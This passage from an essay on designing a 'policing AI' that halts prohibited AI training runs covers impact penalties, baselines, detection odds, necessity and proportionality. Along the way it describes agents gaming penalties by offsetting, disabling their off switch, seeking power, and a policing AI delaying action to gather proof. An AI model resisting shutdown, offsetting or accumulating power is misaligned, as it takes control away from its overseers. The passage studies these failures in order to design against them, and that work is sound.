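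The guidelines do not allow police to depart from them even in a public emergency. This is workable because their ordinary rules already allow for urgent threats. Many American police departments take a similar approach to cars, forbidding officers to shoot at a moving vehicle unless someone inside is threatening them with a weapon other than the vehicle. After terrorists used trucks to kill crowds in Nice and elsewhere, the Police Executive Research Forum, a research and policy organisation, kept the ban and added one narrow exception for such attacks (PERF, 2020). A policing AI's mandate could treat self-copying models in the same way, by naming the case and the highest measure allowed instead of adding a general exception for emergencies.

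Exceptions for urgency also reward delay. A policing AI that notices a suspicious run on day 10 and does nothing until day 19 will no longer have time for mild measures. It may also have a reason to wait, since a run that goes further produces better proof of a breach. The British authorities had a similar reason in Gibraltar, where they wanted enough evidence to convict the suspects, but the European judges thought the danger of letting the suspects in outweighed the need for evidence.

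The AI should still be allowed to act on day 19, because the danger is real regardless of who let it grow. But the reviewer should examine the decision on day 10 as closely as the one on day 19, and the developer should receive compensation for any losses that an earlier question would have prevented. If the AI is often late, the appointing body could require it to send its first question within a day of any unexplained reading. Innocent developers would then receive more questions, but most would need only a few minutes to answer them.

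## Measuring the burden: what impact penalties can and cannot do

To choose the mildest measure that works, a policing AI needs a way to compare how much harm different measures do. A ladder of measures supplies a default order, but it doesn't show whether suspending one large project for a week is worse than carrying out fifty short inspections. For about a decade, machine-learning researchers have tried to quantify something similar, how much an AI disturbs the world while it does its job.

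Impact penalties were first developed for a more modest problem than policing other AI. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path, and its designers can't list every object it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that a ban on irreversible actions would be too rigid, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. An impact penalty is more flexible, since the agent will still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it will walk around the vase if the detour reduces its reward only a little.

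### How the penalty works

Most versions share one form:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state against which the penalty measures change. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the baseline and the current state into a number. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of deviation.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed an early impact penalty that used as its baseline a world in which the AI was never switched on. The paper also capped the task reward, so that the AI could not accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain. A policing AI would need that cap, because without it a grave enough danger would outweigh any penalty, as it does in Alexy's weight formula.

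Later researchers mostly compare three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Some effects are delayed, as when a vase rides a conveyor belt before falling off the end, so researchers usually pair the stepwise baseline with a simulation of what would happen next if the agent did nothing more.

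For the deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues begin with how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state three steps away has 0.97, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. Relative reachability is the average loss across all n possible states, where s is the current state and b the baseline:

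d(s; b) = (1/n) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The "max" means that only losses count. If an action makes some arrangement of the room take three steps instead of one, it adds 0.02 to the sum. If it makes that arrangement impossible, it adds 0.99. The measure therefore penalizes most heavily what the agent can't undo, and the penalty grows with the number of possibilities lost.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, which could be random, and had it learn how well it could pursue each. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

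penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent receives its task reward minus λ times this penalty, divided by the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is the total it could achieve for those goals by waiting. An action that put all the extra goals out of reach would therefore reduce the reward by exactly λ. The idea is that breaking an expensive machine makes most goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers meant to specify and got wrong.

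This measure penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as much as losses, because a measure that counted only losses would let the agent disable its off switch without penalty. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve nearly every goal.

### Sushi, vases and the Game of Life

Krakovna and colleagues tried combinations of baseline and measure in gridworlds, tiny video games in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer while the agent heads for a nearby goal square. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because once the customer had eaten it, it would be gone for good. These agents scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an agent with no penalty scored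 0.8.

The inaction baseline solved this problem but failed in another gridworld, where the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent therefore rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevented this behavior, called offsetting, because it penalizes each action only once, when the agent takes it.

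In 2019, Turner and colleagues added a test with an off switch. Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline and a planning agent passed all five of their gridworld tests. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two, one by disabling the switch and the other by offsetting. The agents normally had 30 random extra goals, but five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The choice of λ mattered a lot. Reaching the goal square earned 1 point and ended the game, which put every extra goal out of reach and incurred a penalty of λ, so with λ above 1 the agent never finished its job.

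The stepwise baseline also has a weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that must open the front door to go to the shops. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, but from then on a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. The paper returns to the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that would have been possible if it had done nothing. An approximate version of the method interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per game on average without this restriction and 0.05 times with it.

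*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the attainable utility penalty in worlds with billions of states, whereas a gridworld may have only a few dozen. The worlds were built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the side effects were damage to green patterns, which did not affect its reward. On four tasks, the penalty cut this damage to about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of what an unpenalised agent caused. On the 39% task, where cells appeared at random, the penalised agent also collected 11% more reward.

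On that task, a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. This penalty worked well only where little moved by itself. At high values of λ, even the attainable utility agent stopped moving. These results are encouraging for a general method in which nobody specified what to protect, but the agents were mostly tested in worlds they had trained in, and no other agent in those worlds had its own plans.

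### What researchers have done with the idea since

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility in a mathematical design for an AI that stays open to correction and shutdown. The AI has five objectives in strict order: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid impact, and do the task. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure on a higher objective. Nayebi proves that the AI always waits for human approval in a simple one-step game, and that in longer games with learned, slightly inaccurate objectives, the chance of a violation has a calculable upper limit. The impact measure works for conversations of about 4,000 words or word fragments, but extending it to agents that use tools for hours is unfinished work.

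The design ranks avoiding impact above the AI's task, which would be too strict for a policing AI. It compares each action with a baseline in which the AI does nothing and the world stays exactly as it is. If the AI must preserve a developer's ability to finish its run, any suspension counts as impact, and avoiding that impact takes priority over policing.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep a single adjustable weight. Several weaker AI models score each action that a stronger one proposes, and the penalty is how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious default action. After each step, λ rises if the action did harm and falls slightly if it didn't:

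new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the user will accept, and η sets how fast λ changes. In a text adventure whose choices are labelled for ethical violations, the unpenalised agent committed violations on 21.5% of steps. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The agent lost about a quarter of its game reward under the strictest target and none under the loosest. The method also kept violations close to the target in a test on software tasks.

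Other recent work counts particular harms instead of change in general. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the harm rate, measured against a reference action, from the expected outcome. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a benign task but does damage along the way, such as deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and found violations in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. Telling an AI to do "only as much as necessary" is also ambiguous, so it may carry a similar risk.

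### Why policing is a hard case

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) define interference as departing from the default course of events for any purpose other than the task. This definition works for a robot that only has to reach a goal square, because its task doesn't involve the sushi. But a policing AI's task is to change what others do, which requires some interference. The penalty therefore has to separate necessary interference from excess, and none of the usual baselines does this well.

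With a starting-state baseline, the AI would have a reason to stop lawful research as well as forbidden research, because every new model changes the world. It would interfere with progress as the gridworld agent interfered with the sushi. Unlike the Gatekeeper, it would hold technology back only because of how someone defined "little impact".

The inaction baseline has nearly the opposite effect. If a rogue superintelligence would have transformed the world, preventing it counts as an enormous deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this problem with an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it, because saving everyone is a large impact. They suggest using two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate and acts as though the other were switched off. The laser would miss if the other AI were off, so each can give the right answer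 and still expect to have little impact. But this fails if either can find out that the other is running, so it suits a single calculation much better than police work.

Offsetting could lead a policing AI to undo the good it did. It could stop a forbidden run, collect its reward and then let the run resume, as the gridworld agent put the vase back. But a policing AI should offset some of its actions, for example by returning seized chips and restarting a run that turned out to be permitted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that a new baseline is needed to allow the good kind of offsetting and prevent the bad, because existing baselines either allow both or prevent both.

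The stepwise baseline removes both. If the AI suspends a run on Monday, the suspension is part of the baseline by Tuesday. Leaving it in place then incurs no penalty, and lifting it may incur one if the measure counts all change. The simulations cause another problem because, as Lindner and colleagues note, they usually assume the agent does nothing after its current action, which leaves out any later steps it plans to take. A policing AI would therefore judge a one-week suspension as though it would never lift it.

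The ladder's automatic expiry fixes much of this, because restrictions then end unless the policing AI renews them. A short suspension stays short in the simulation, and the policing AI incurs a new penalty each time it renews one.

Doing nothing is sometimes the harshest option. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a motorway, where inaction means a crash. If a policing AI signed the licences for chips like those Aguirre proposes, its inaction would shut down every data centre it supervised. With inaction as the baseline, each signature would count as a deviation, so the baseline should instead be renewing the licences as usual.

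### A toy case

An invented example shows how much an impact penalty depends on its baseline. Ten AI projects are under way. If nobody acts, one of them will produce a forbidden superintelligence within a month and destroy the other nine. If somebody stops it, six of the nine will release a new model that month and three will stay at their present stage.

The policing AI can observe, suspend the forbidden run, or freeze all ten projects. Stopping the run earns 12 points, and λ is 2. The deviation is the number of projects that end the month at a different stage than in the baseline.

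| Baseline | Observe | Suspend one run | Freeze all ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World at the start | 0 − 2 × 10 = −20 | 12 − 2 × 6 = 0 | 12 − 2 × 0 = 12 | Freeze |
| World if the AI does nothing | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 | 12 − 2 × 10 = −8 | 12 − 2 × 10 = −8 | Observe |
| World in which the run stops without the AI | 0 − 2 × 0 = 0 | 12 − 2 × 0 = 12 | 12 − 2 × 6 = 0 | Suspend |

The bottom row compares only worlds in which the run stops, with and without the AI, so observing produces no deviation there and earns nothing either. The stepwise baseline would give the same result as the middle row because the AI makes only one decision.

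Adjusting λ doesn't fix the other two baselines. With the starting state as the baseline, freezing scores better than suspension at any λ above zero. With inaction as the baseline, an AI with λ below 1.2 would act but have no reason to prefer suspending one run to freezing all ten, since both outcomes differ from the disaster in all ten projects.

Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, doesn't help either. Measured against the starting state, suspending and freezing tie because neither sets any project back. Measured against inaction, they tie again because each leaves only the forbidden project worse off than it would have been. The second tie is more worrying because almost any treatment of the nine lawful projects counts as an improvement over a catastrophe. A policing AI that believes it is preventing one could therefore impose almost any restriction on those projects and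 still record hardly any burden.

### Exempting the effect that the mandate requires

The baseline in the bottom row adapts Armstrong and Levinstein's idea for letting a low-impact AI do something useful. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its owners will announce whether the stock beat all the others. A random pick would do so one time in a thousand. The AI must keep its impact low compared with a world in which the random pick happened to win. It can therefore improve the odds of that one result, but everything else should look as it would have after a lucky guess.

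For a policing AI, the exempted result could be an inspector's announcement that a particular run stayed under the legal limit. If human inspectors sometimes stop such runs on their own, the comparison is sensible, and the AI's burden is whatever it does beyond what they would have done. But if only a war or a long power cut would otherwise have stopped the run, the baseline includes that event, and the AI could do comparable damage without penalty. The mandate should therefore specify how the run stops in the comparison, for example through an ordinary, lawful halt.

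The wording of the exemption also matters, because the penalty doesn't apply to anything the exemption covers. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt an AI's message from the penalty, and they warn that the message can still be very dangerous. An exemption worded "This run stays below 10²⁴ operations" is narrow enough to be fairly safe, but "No rival superintelligence exists" would exempt nearly everything the penalty is meant to restrain.

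An exemption also has to cover the consequences of success. If it covers only the stopped run, the survival of the nine other projects still counts as a deviation, and the AI has a reason to offset it. Lindner and colleagues suggest diagramming causes and effects and exempting whatever follows from reaching the goal, while still penalising what the agent does along the way. They saw how to do this for a task with a definite end, but not for one that earns reward continuously. Stopping a single run is the first kind of task but policing as a whole is not, so a drafter would probably have to apply the exemption case by case.

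### Counting what other people can still do

Attainable utility measures what the agent itself can achieve. This is a reasonable stand-in for what people care about in the vase experiments, because a broken vase is equally useless to everyone, but a poor one for the burden of policing, which falls on others. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of these measures and gives priority to a constraint that protects the affected party, letting the agent pursue its own objective within it.

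The measure can be adapted by applying the loss-only rule to other people's goals. This formula is an illustration:

burden = Σⱼ wⱼ × Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼ(baseline) − Vᵢⱼ(after the measure), 0)

Here j indexes the developers and bystanders, i indexes each one's goals, V is how well j can still achieve goal i, and w is the weight given to j. Bystanders belong in the sum because side effects matter mainly when they harm other people. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes, if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it.

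Suppose a developer's only goal is to finish a lawful training run, and each day of delay reduces the value of finishing by 1%. A seven-day suspension reduces that value by about 7%, and a 90-day seizure reduces it by about 60%. Deleting the weights of a model that the developer could retrain in 20 days reduces it by only about 18%. By this measure deletion is much milder than seizure, which reverses their order on the ladder. One reason is that the calculation includes the delay but not the price of 20 more days of computing. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the same gap in relative reachability, which counts the time needed to reach a state but not the cost of getting there. Adding the price would help, but deletion could still look milder than it does on the ladder.

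A drafter also has to decide which losses are bad, and how bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and has to minimise the mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a policing AI that minimises the number of suspended projects might stop one hospital's diagnostic system to spare three games studios. The drafter has to weight losses to reflect such differences, and give no weight to the loss of the forbidden goal itself, since otherwise losing a superintelligence would count as the largest burden.

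The formula requires information that the AI may have no right to. To estimate how much a suspension would harm a company, the AI would have to know the company's plans, contracts and finances, so trying to be considerate could make it much more intrusive. Developers could volunteer the details, but they would be tempted to exaggerate. A short standard list of interests in the mandate might work better, such as finishing lawful work on time, keeping secrets and keeping services running. The AI could estimate the harm to each from what it already sees, and developers could submit evidence of unusual losses.

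Overman and Bayati's method could be used to build this because it accepts scores from almost any source. One model could score each proposed measure from the developer's perspective, and another from the perspective of the hospital that uses the developer's product. But the method needs a default action that does no harm, and a policing AI that detects a real danger may not have one.

### Charging the police for their own power

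*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also proposes penalising influence, so that an agent avoids positions from which it could easily cause side effects, even when those positions would be convenient. Attainable utility already does this to some extent, because it counts the agent's own gains as impact. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the method as a way to limit power-seeking. Limiting power may be the most valuable use of an impact penalty for a policing AI, because its power is easier to observe than the burden it imposes on others.

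If applied carelessly, the penalty would push the AI to destroy resources rather than seize them. An AI that seizes a thousand chips and can use them is penalized for the abilities it gains, whereas destroying the chips would gain it much less and so incur a smaller penalty. A simple remedy is for an independent custodian to hold anything the AI seizes, so that seizure adds nothing to the AI's abilities.

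A harder problem is that the penalty can't distinguish an attack by a rogue from a lawful order to shut down. In the 2019 tests, an agent that disabled its off switch received a large penalty, because shutdown would have left it unable to achieve anything. A policing AI that stopped a rogue superintelligence from disabling it would receive the same kind of penalty for the same reason. A low enough λ would let the AI resist both the rogue and the shutdown order, and raising λ far enough would prevent it from resisting either.

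A fixed inventory is probably a better baseline for power than a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. The mandate could state how many chips, how much money and which digital keys the policing AI may hold, and the AI would be penalized for holding anything more. Stopping the rogue AI would incur no penalty as long as the policing AI held no more afterwards than its inventory allowed. Resisting shutdown would also incur no penalty under this measure, so a separate rule would have to forbid it, as Nayebi's ranking does.

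A hard limit may be better still for the most dangerous resources, because an AI can decide that a penalty is worth accepting. The limit should cover all copies of the system together because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, a series of low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. An example would be a thousand copies that each rent a few more chips than they need.

### Who sets λ

Every version of the penalty except a strict ranking or a hard limit needs a value for λ, and the experiments give little guidance on how to choose one outside a game. Turner and colleagues describe λ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may be wrong. For Lindner and colleagues, it also converts units, because reward and impact may not be on comparable scales. In policing, λ weighs burden against safety by setting how many days of a lawful developer's time are worth a given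 reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to use the obvious method of starting with a very high λ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The range of λ that is both safe and useful may be so narrow that a million small reductions could produce no action and the next could lead to dangerous behaviour. In some cases there may be no such range, as in the toy case with the inaction baseline, where the AI either lets the disaster happen or has no reason not to freeze everyone.

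Overman and Bayati's rule adjusts λ automatically, which seems well suited to small, frequent measures. An appointing body could decide that at most 1% of queries and inspections should turn out unjustified, and λ would rise whenever the AI exceeded that rate. But Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The rule also needs feedback soon after each action on whether the action did harm, and when a policing AI suspends a run, people may never find out what the run would have produced.

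The body that appoints the policing AI and sets the level of protection in its mandate should also set λ, the weight on the impact penalty. The two decisions belong together because a demand for near-perfect safety means little if λ is so high that the AI never acts. The policing AI should not set λ itself, just as it should not choose its own level of protection. Nor should a developer that competes with the targets. The targets should not set it either, because they would all have reason to make it as high as possible.

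The appointing body can set a limit on impact and leave engineers to find the λ that produces it, since Lindner and colleagues note that each λ corresponds to an implied limit. A legislature can debate "no more than 200 project-days of lawful work lost a year" but not "λ = 0.67". The engineers would have to recalculate λ whenever the AI or its task changed, and publish the result, because the same λ could produce a much harsher system after an upgrade.

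## Choosing a measure when the evidence is uncertain

Even after an appointing body has decided how many days of lawful work a gain in safety is worth, a policing AI will have trouble applying that rate, because it will usually only suspect that a training run breaks the rules. Suppose developers start 10,000 large training runs a year, and 5 of them are prohibited. A detector catches 95% of the prohibited runs and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. This detector would be better than the AI auditors that Hall and Thompson tested.

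In an average year the detector flags 4.75 prohibited runs and about 100 lawful ones. A flagged run has only a 4.5% chance of being prohibited, because lawful runs outnumber prohibited ones by about 2,000 to 1.

Suppose the policing AI suspends every flagged run for seven days, the longest suspension the ladder of measures allows, and this permanently ends any prohibited run. Lawful developers would lose about 700 project-days a year, where a project-day is a one-day delay to one run. For each prohibited run the AI stopped, 21 lawful developers would each lose a week.

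Inspecting every flagged run is easier to defend. If an inspection takes a day, lawful developers lose about 100 project-days. If the AI then suspends only the runs that fail inspection, and inspectors fail 90% of the prohibited runs they see and 2% of the lawful ones, the AI would suspend about 4.3 prohibited runs and 2 lawful ones a year. The chance that a suspended run is prohibited rises from 4.5% to 68%, and the total burden is only 114 project-days. But about 0.73 prohibited runs now finish each year, up from 0.25. Anthropic's two-stage classifier involves the same kind of trade-off.

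Before any check, the odds that a run is prohibited are 1 to 1,999. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a prohibited run as a lawful one, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 21. Inspectors are 45 times as likely to fail a prohibited run as a lawful one, so a failed inspection raises the odds to about 2 to 1. One more check of the same quality would raise them to 96 to 1, or 99%. A drafter could use these odds to put numbers on the ladder's triggers. In this example, a flag alone falls far short of "more likely than not", but a flag and a failed inspection together are enough.

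This multiplication works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. An unusual but lawful training method might cause both the detector and the inspectors to flag a lawful run by mistake. If inspectors failed 20% of the lawful runs that reached them, the AI would suspend 20 lawful runs a year, and four in five suspensions would be wrong.

### Comparing each measure with the milder ones

Inspection does less harm than suspension but stops fewer runs, so it isn't obvious which is "necessary". Philosophers of self-defence face the same difficulty, because a less harmful defence is often less likely to work. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Seth Lazar, 2012) starts from the everyday idea that harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat with less, and then revises it.

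One repair is to count harm to everybody, but give more weight to harm to bystanders than to harm to the attacker. Another is to judge the defender by the evidence available at the time. Shooting an attacker can still be necessary if the defender did not know about a hidden button that would have raised a barrier between them.

The definition of least restrictive means is hardest to repair when the options differ in their chance of success. Lazar imagines a defender who can either disarm his attacker, which would break her rib and give him a 50% chance of survival, or shoot her dead, which would give him a 90% chance. If disarming her counts as an alternative whenever it has any chance of success, he would have to try it even at 10%. If it counts only when its chance is equal or better, he may kill her just to raise his chance of survival from 85% to 90%. Replacing "equal" with "similar"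 moves the threshold, but the same kind of counterexample arises there.

Lazar therefore abandons thresholds. On his account, a harm is necessary only if, compared with every less harmful option, the extra harm it is likely to prevent justifies the extra harm it risks. He writes each option as a pair, [harm inflicted, harm averted]. Between [10, 10] and [15, 14], the defender must reject the second option because it inflicts five more units of harm to prevent only four more.

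The same comparison works for the training runs once lost work and prevented harm are measured in the same unit. Suppose that letting a prohibited run finish is as bad as losing 500 project-days of lawful work. Inspection followed by suspension then loses 114 project-days and prevents harm equivalent to 2,138, while suspending every flagged run loses 700 and prevents harm equivalent to 2,375. Suspending every flagged run prevents over three times as much harm as it causes, so it looks reasonable compared with doing nothing. Compared with inspection, it loses another 586 project-days to prevent additional harm equivalent to only 237, so it is unnecessary.

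These figures exclude the burden on prohibited runs. The omission hardly matters because about 95% of the developers whose runs the detector flags are bystanders in Lazar's sense.

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka (2008) treats the two conditions as independent. A war can be the only way to achieve some good and still do more harm than that good justifies. Lazar thinks the conditions are more closely connected. Doing nothing is usually one of the less harmful options, so a measure that passes Lazar's comparison with all of those options has already passed the proportionality test.

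The exception is when every option does harm. Lazar's example is a man standing on a pressure pad while an attacker tries to break his wrist. If he keeps his foot down, a dart kills the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart puts her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is the mildest option, but a year in hospital is still out of proportion to a broken wrist. A policing AI should therefore always have "do nothing" as an option, and the mandate should keep a separate proportionality test for cases where doing nothing is impossible.

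McMahan independently reached a similar view in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. In one case, ten attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99% chance of saving everyone, or kill just one by a method that is certain to work but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer must take the 99% chance. This seems right, since raising the chance of saving 100 people from 99% to 100% saves one more life on average, but doing so here kills two bystanders.

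Protecting bystanders doesn't always take priority over sparing wrongdoers, though. McMahan thinks a victim should give a bystander a painful bruise rather than kill the attacker. Similarly, a policing AI should probably impose an hour's delay on a lawful company that shares a cluster with a guilty developer rather than destroy the developer's only copy of a model.

Several options can satisfy Lazar's definition, and he lets the defender choose a gentler one and accept more risk. A policing AI would be accepting that risk on behalf of other people. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to protect a victim has less freedom to choose a gentler option that puts the victim at more risk, though he leaves the question open. This is another reason to let the appointing body set the level of protection.

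### A price for each missed run

Lazar uses numbers only as illustrations and leaves the comparison to judgement. A machine that makes thousands of these choices needs an exchange rate. The price of residual risk is the number of project-days that the appointing body would give up to stop one more prohibited run. The AI then chooses the measure with the lowest total:

total = lawful project-days lost + price × prohibited runs missed

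Suppose the appointing body decides that 0.25 missed runs a year is too many. Engineers offer two systems that examine every run before it starts instead of waiting for a flag. The stricter one delays each run by ten days and stops 99.9% of the prohibited ones. The milder one delays each run by one day and stops 99.5%. Under a strict rule of equal effectiveness, which lawyers dispute, the milder system does not count as an alternative, so the AI has to use the stricter one even though it delays each run ten times as long.

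In a world with five prohibited runs a year, the stricter system misses one run every 200 years and the milder one misses one every 40. The difference is 0.02 runs a year, for which lawful developers lose another 90,000 project-days. That comes to 4.5 million project-days for each additional run stopped. With a stated price, the choice looks like this:

| Price of one missed run, in project-days | Best measure | Prohibited runs missed per year | Lawful project-days lost per year |
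|---|---|---|---|
| Under 27 | Do nothing | 5 | 0 |
| 27 to 1,230 | Inspect flagged runs and suspend those that fail | 0.73 | 114 |
| 1,230 to 41,000 | Suspend every flagged run | 0.25 | 700 |
| 41,000 to 4.5 million | Milder check of every run | 0.025 | 10,000 |
| Over 4.5 million | Stricter check of every run | 0.005 | 100,000 |

The low odds behind each flag therefore don't settle whether to suspend, because the decision also depends on how much harm could follow if the flag is right. A 4.5% chance that a building contains a bomb is a good reason to evacuate it, even though the same chance that a car is illegally parked would be a poor reason to tow it.

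This trade-off may be easier to discuss in money. If a project-day is worth $100,000 (an invented figure), the stricter check is justified only if a missed run does more than $450 billion of damage on average.

It would be much harder to know that the two systems stop 99.9% and 99.5%. The milder one would miss a run only once in 40 years, so several decades without a miss would hardly distinguish them. A policing AI should not be able to justify ten times the burden with a difference it has only estimated.

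McMahan raises a more theoretical problem for comparing measures two at a time. Measure A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C, because something may matter between A and C that didn't matter in the other comparisons. Using a single price avoids this by giving every measure one total, but the total leaves out whatever caused the problem. For example, it counts 10,000 developers who each lose a day the same as 100 developers who each lose 100 days, although the second group might go out of business.

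### When a missed run could kill everyone

Suppose a missed run has some chance, r, of causing human extinction, and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million. Extinction would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the stricter check would be worth its burden if r were above about 1 in 180,000.

If a large training run takes 100 days on average, banning all of them would lose about a million project-days a year. The calculation would favor a ban if r were above about 1 in 4,400, even though the ban would prevent only one missed run in 200 years. Someone who also counted all the people who might live in the future would want a ban at almost any r above zero. People could still use existing AI under such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.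 But the reasoning that supports the ban could also justify searching homes for chips, and "only as much as necessary" would then rule out almost nothing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, exploring where this reasoning leads, compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, people have very varied motives, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate.

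Part of the remedy would be preventive policing able to stop nearly everyone who prepares an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. By comparison, suspending every flagged run in the example would affect 21 innocent developers for each guilty one, and only for a week.

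Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It describes what a general capacity to survive black balls would require, and he leaves open whether that capacity would be worth its drawbacks. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, its author accepts that he makes only this narrower claim but still thinks it is wrong. The author reads the panopticon as mostly a rhetorical device, a concrete picture of what the huge expected value of avoiding extinction might justify.

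Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating risks as threats. A threat is close and has a direct cause, which is why governments can claim emergency powers against it. A risk can be distant and merely possible, and there are always more possible dangers, so emergency measures can spread much further than anyone first wanted. Hobson and Corry also warn that whoever defines the danger gains power, and may pursue the interests of a few strong states in the name of humanity. Their argument is conceptual and historical and includes no measurements, but the example supports it. For a kind of training run that nobody has tried, an official could defend an r of 1 in 10,000, which leads to the stricter check, or 1 in 1,000, which leads to a ban, and nobody could show which was right.

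### Counting the danger from the police

A policing AI powerful enough to prevent extinction might also be powerful enough to cause it, or something comparable. If so, the calculation should include that risk too.

If r is 1 in 1,000, the stricter check stops 0.02 more runs a year than the milder one and so lowers the yearly chance of extinction by a further 1 in 50,000. If giving the AI the extra powers for the stricter check raises the yearly chance of an equally bad disaster by more than that, the stricter check makes everyone less safe. This is true however bad extinction is, because the other disaster is just as bad. Milder measures are easier to justify. Inspecting flagged runs lowers the yearly risk by about 1 in 230, so it would be worthwhile even if the inspecting system added a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000.

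Forethought describes one way such a disaster could happen. If every colony in space had an identical nightwatchman, a bug in the design would endanger all of them at once. Using different designs makes a shared failure less likely but increases the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, ten unrelated designs have almost a 10% chance of including a bad one. That risk may be acceptable if a failure harms only one colony, but not if one colony can destroy the universe.

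Another danger is that nobody could correct the policing AI. The strength that protects the system proposed in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* from attackers would also protect any mistake in its goals. The author believes that a limited role would keep the system from locking in a bad future, but presents this as an intuition.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that growing surveillance may bring creeping totalitarianism. This would lead more people to want civilisation destroyed, which would seem to call for still more surveillance. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. He suggests milder measures, such as mapping future technologies to find the dangerous ones in advance, and working to reduce totalitarianism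 and deradicalise its victims. But he accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

A novel is weak evidence, and in the example attempts at prohibited runs would have to rise fivefold, from 5 a year to 25, before the stricter check missed as many as the milder one does now. A smaller increase could be enough if the angrier developers were also better at hiding their runs.

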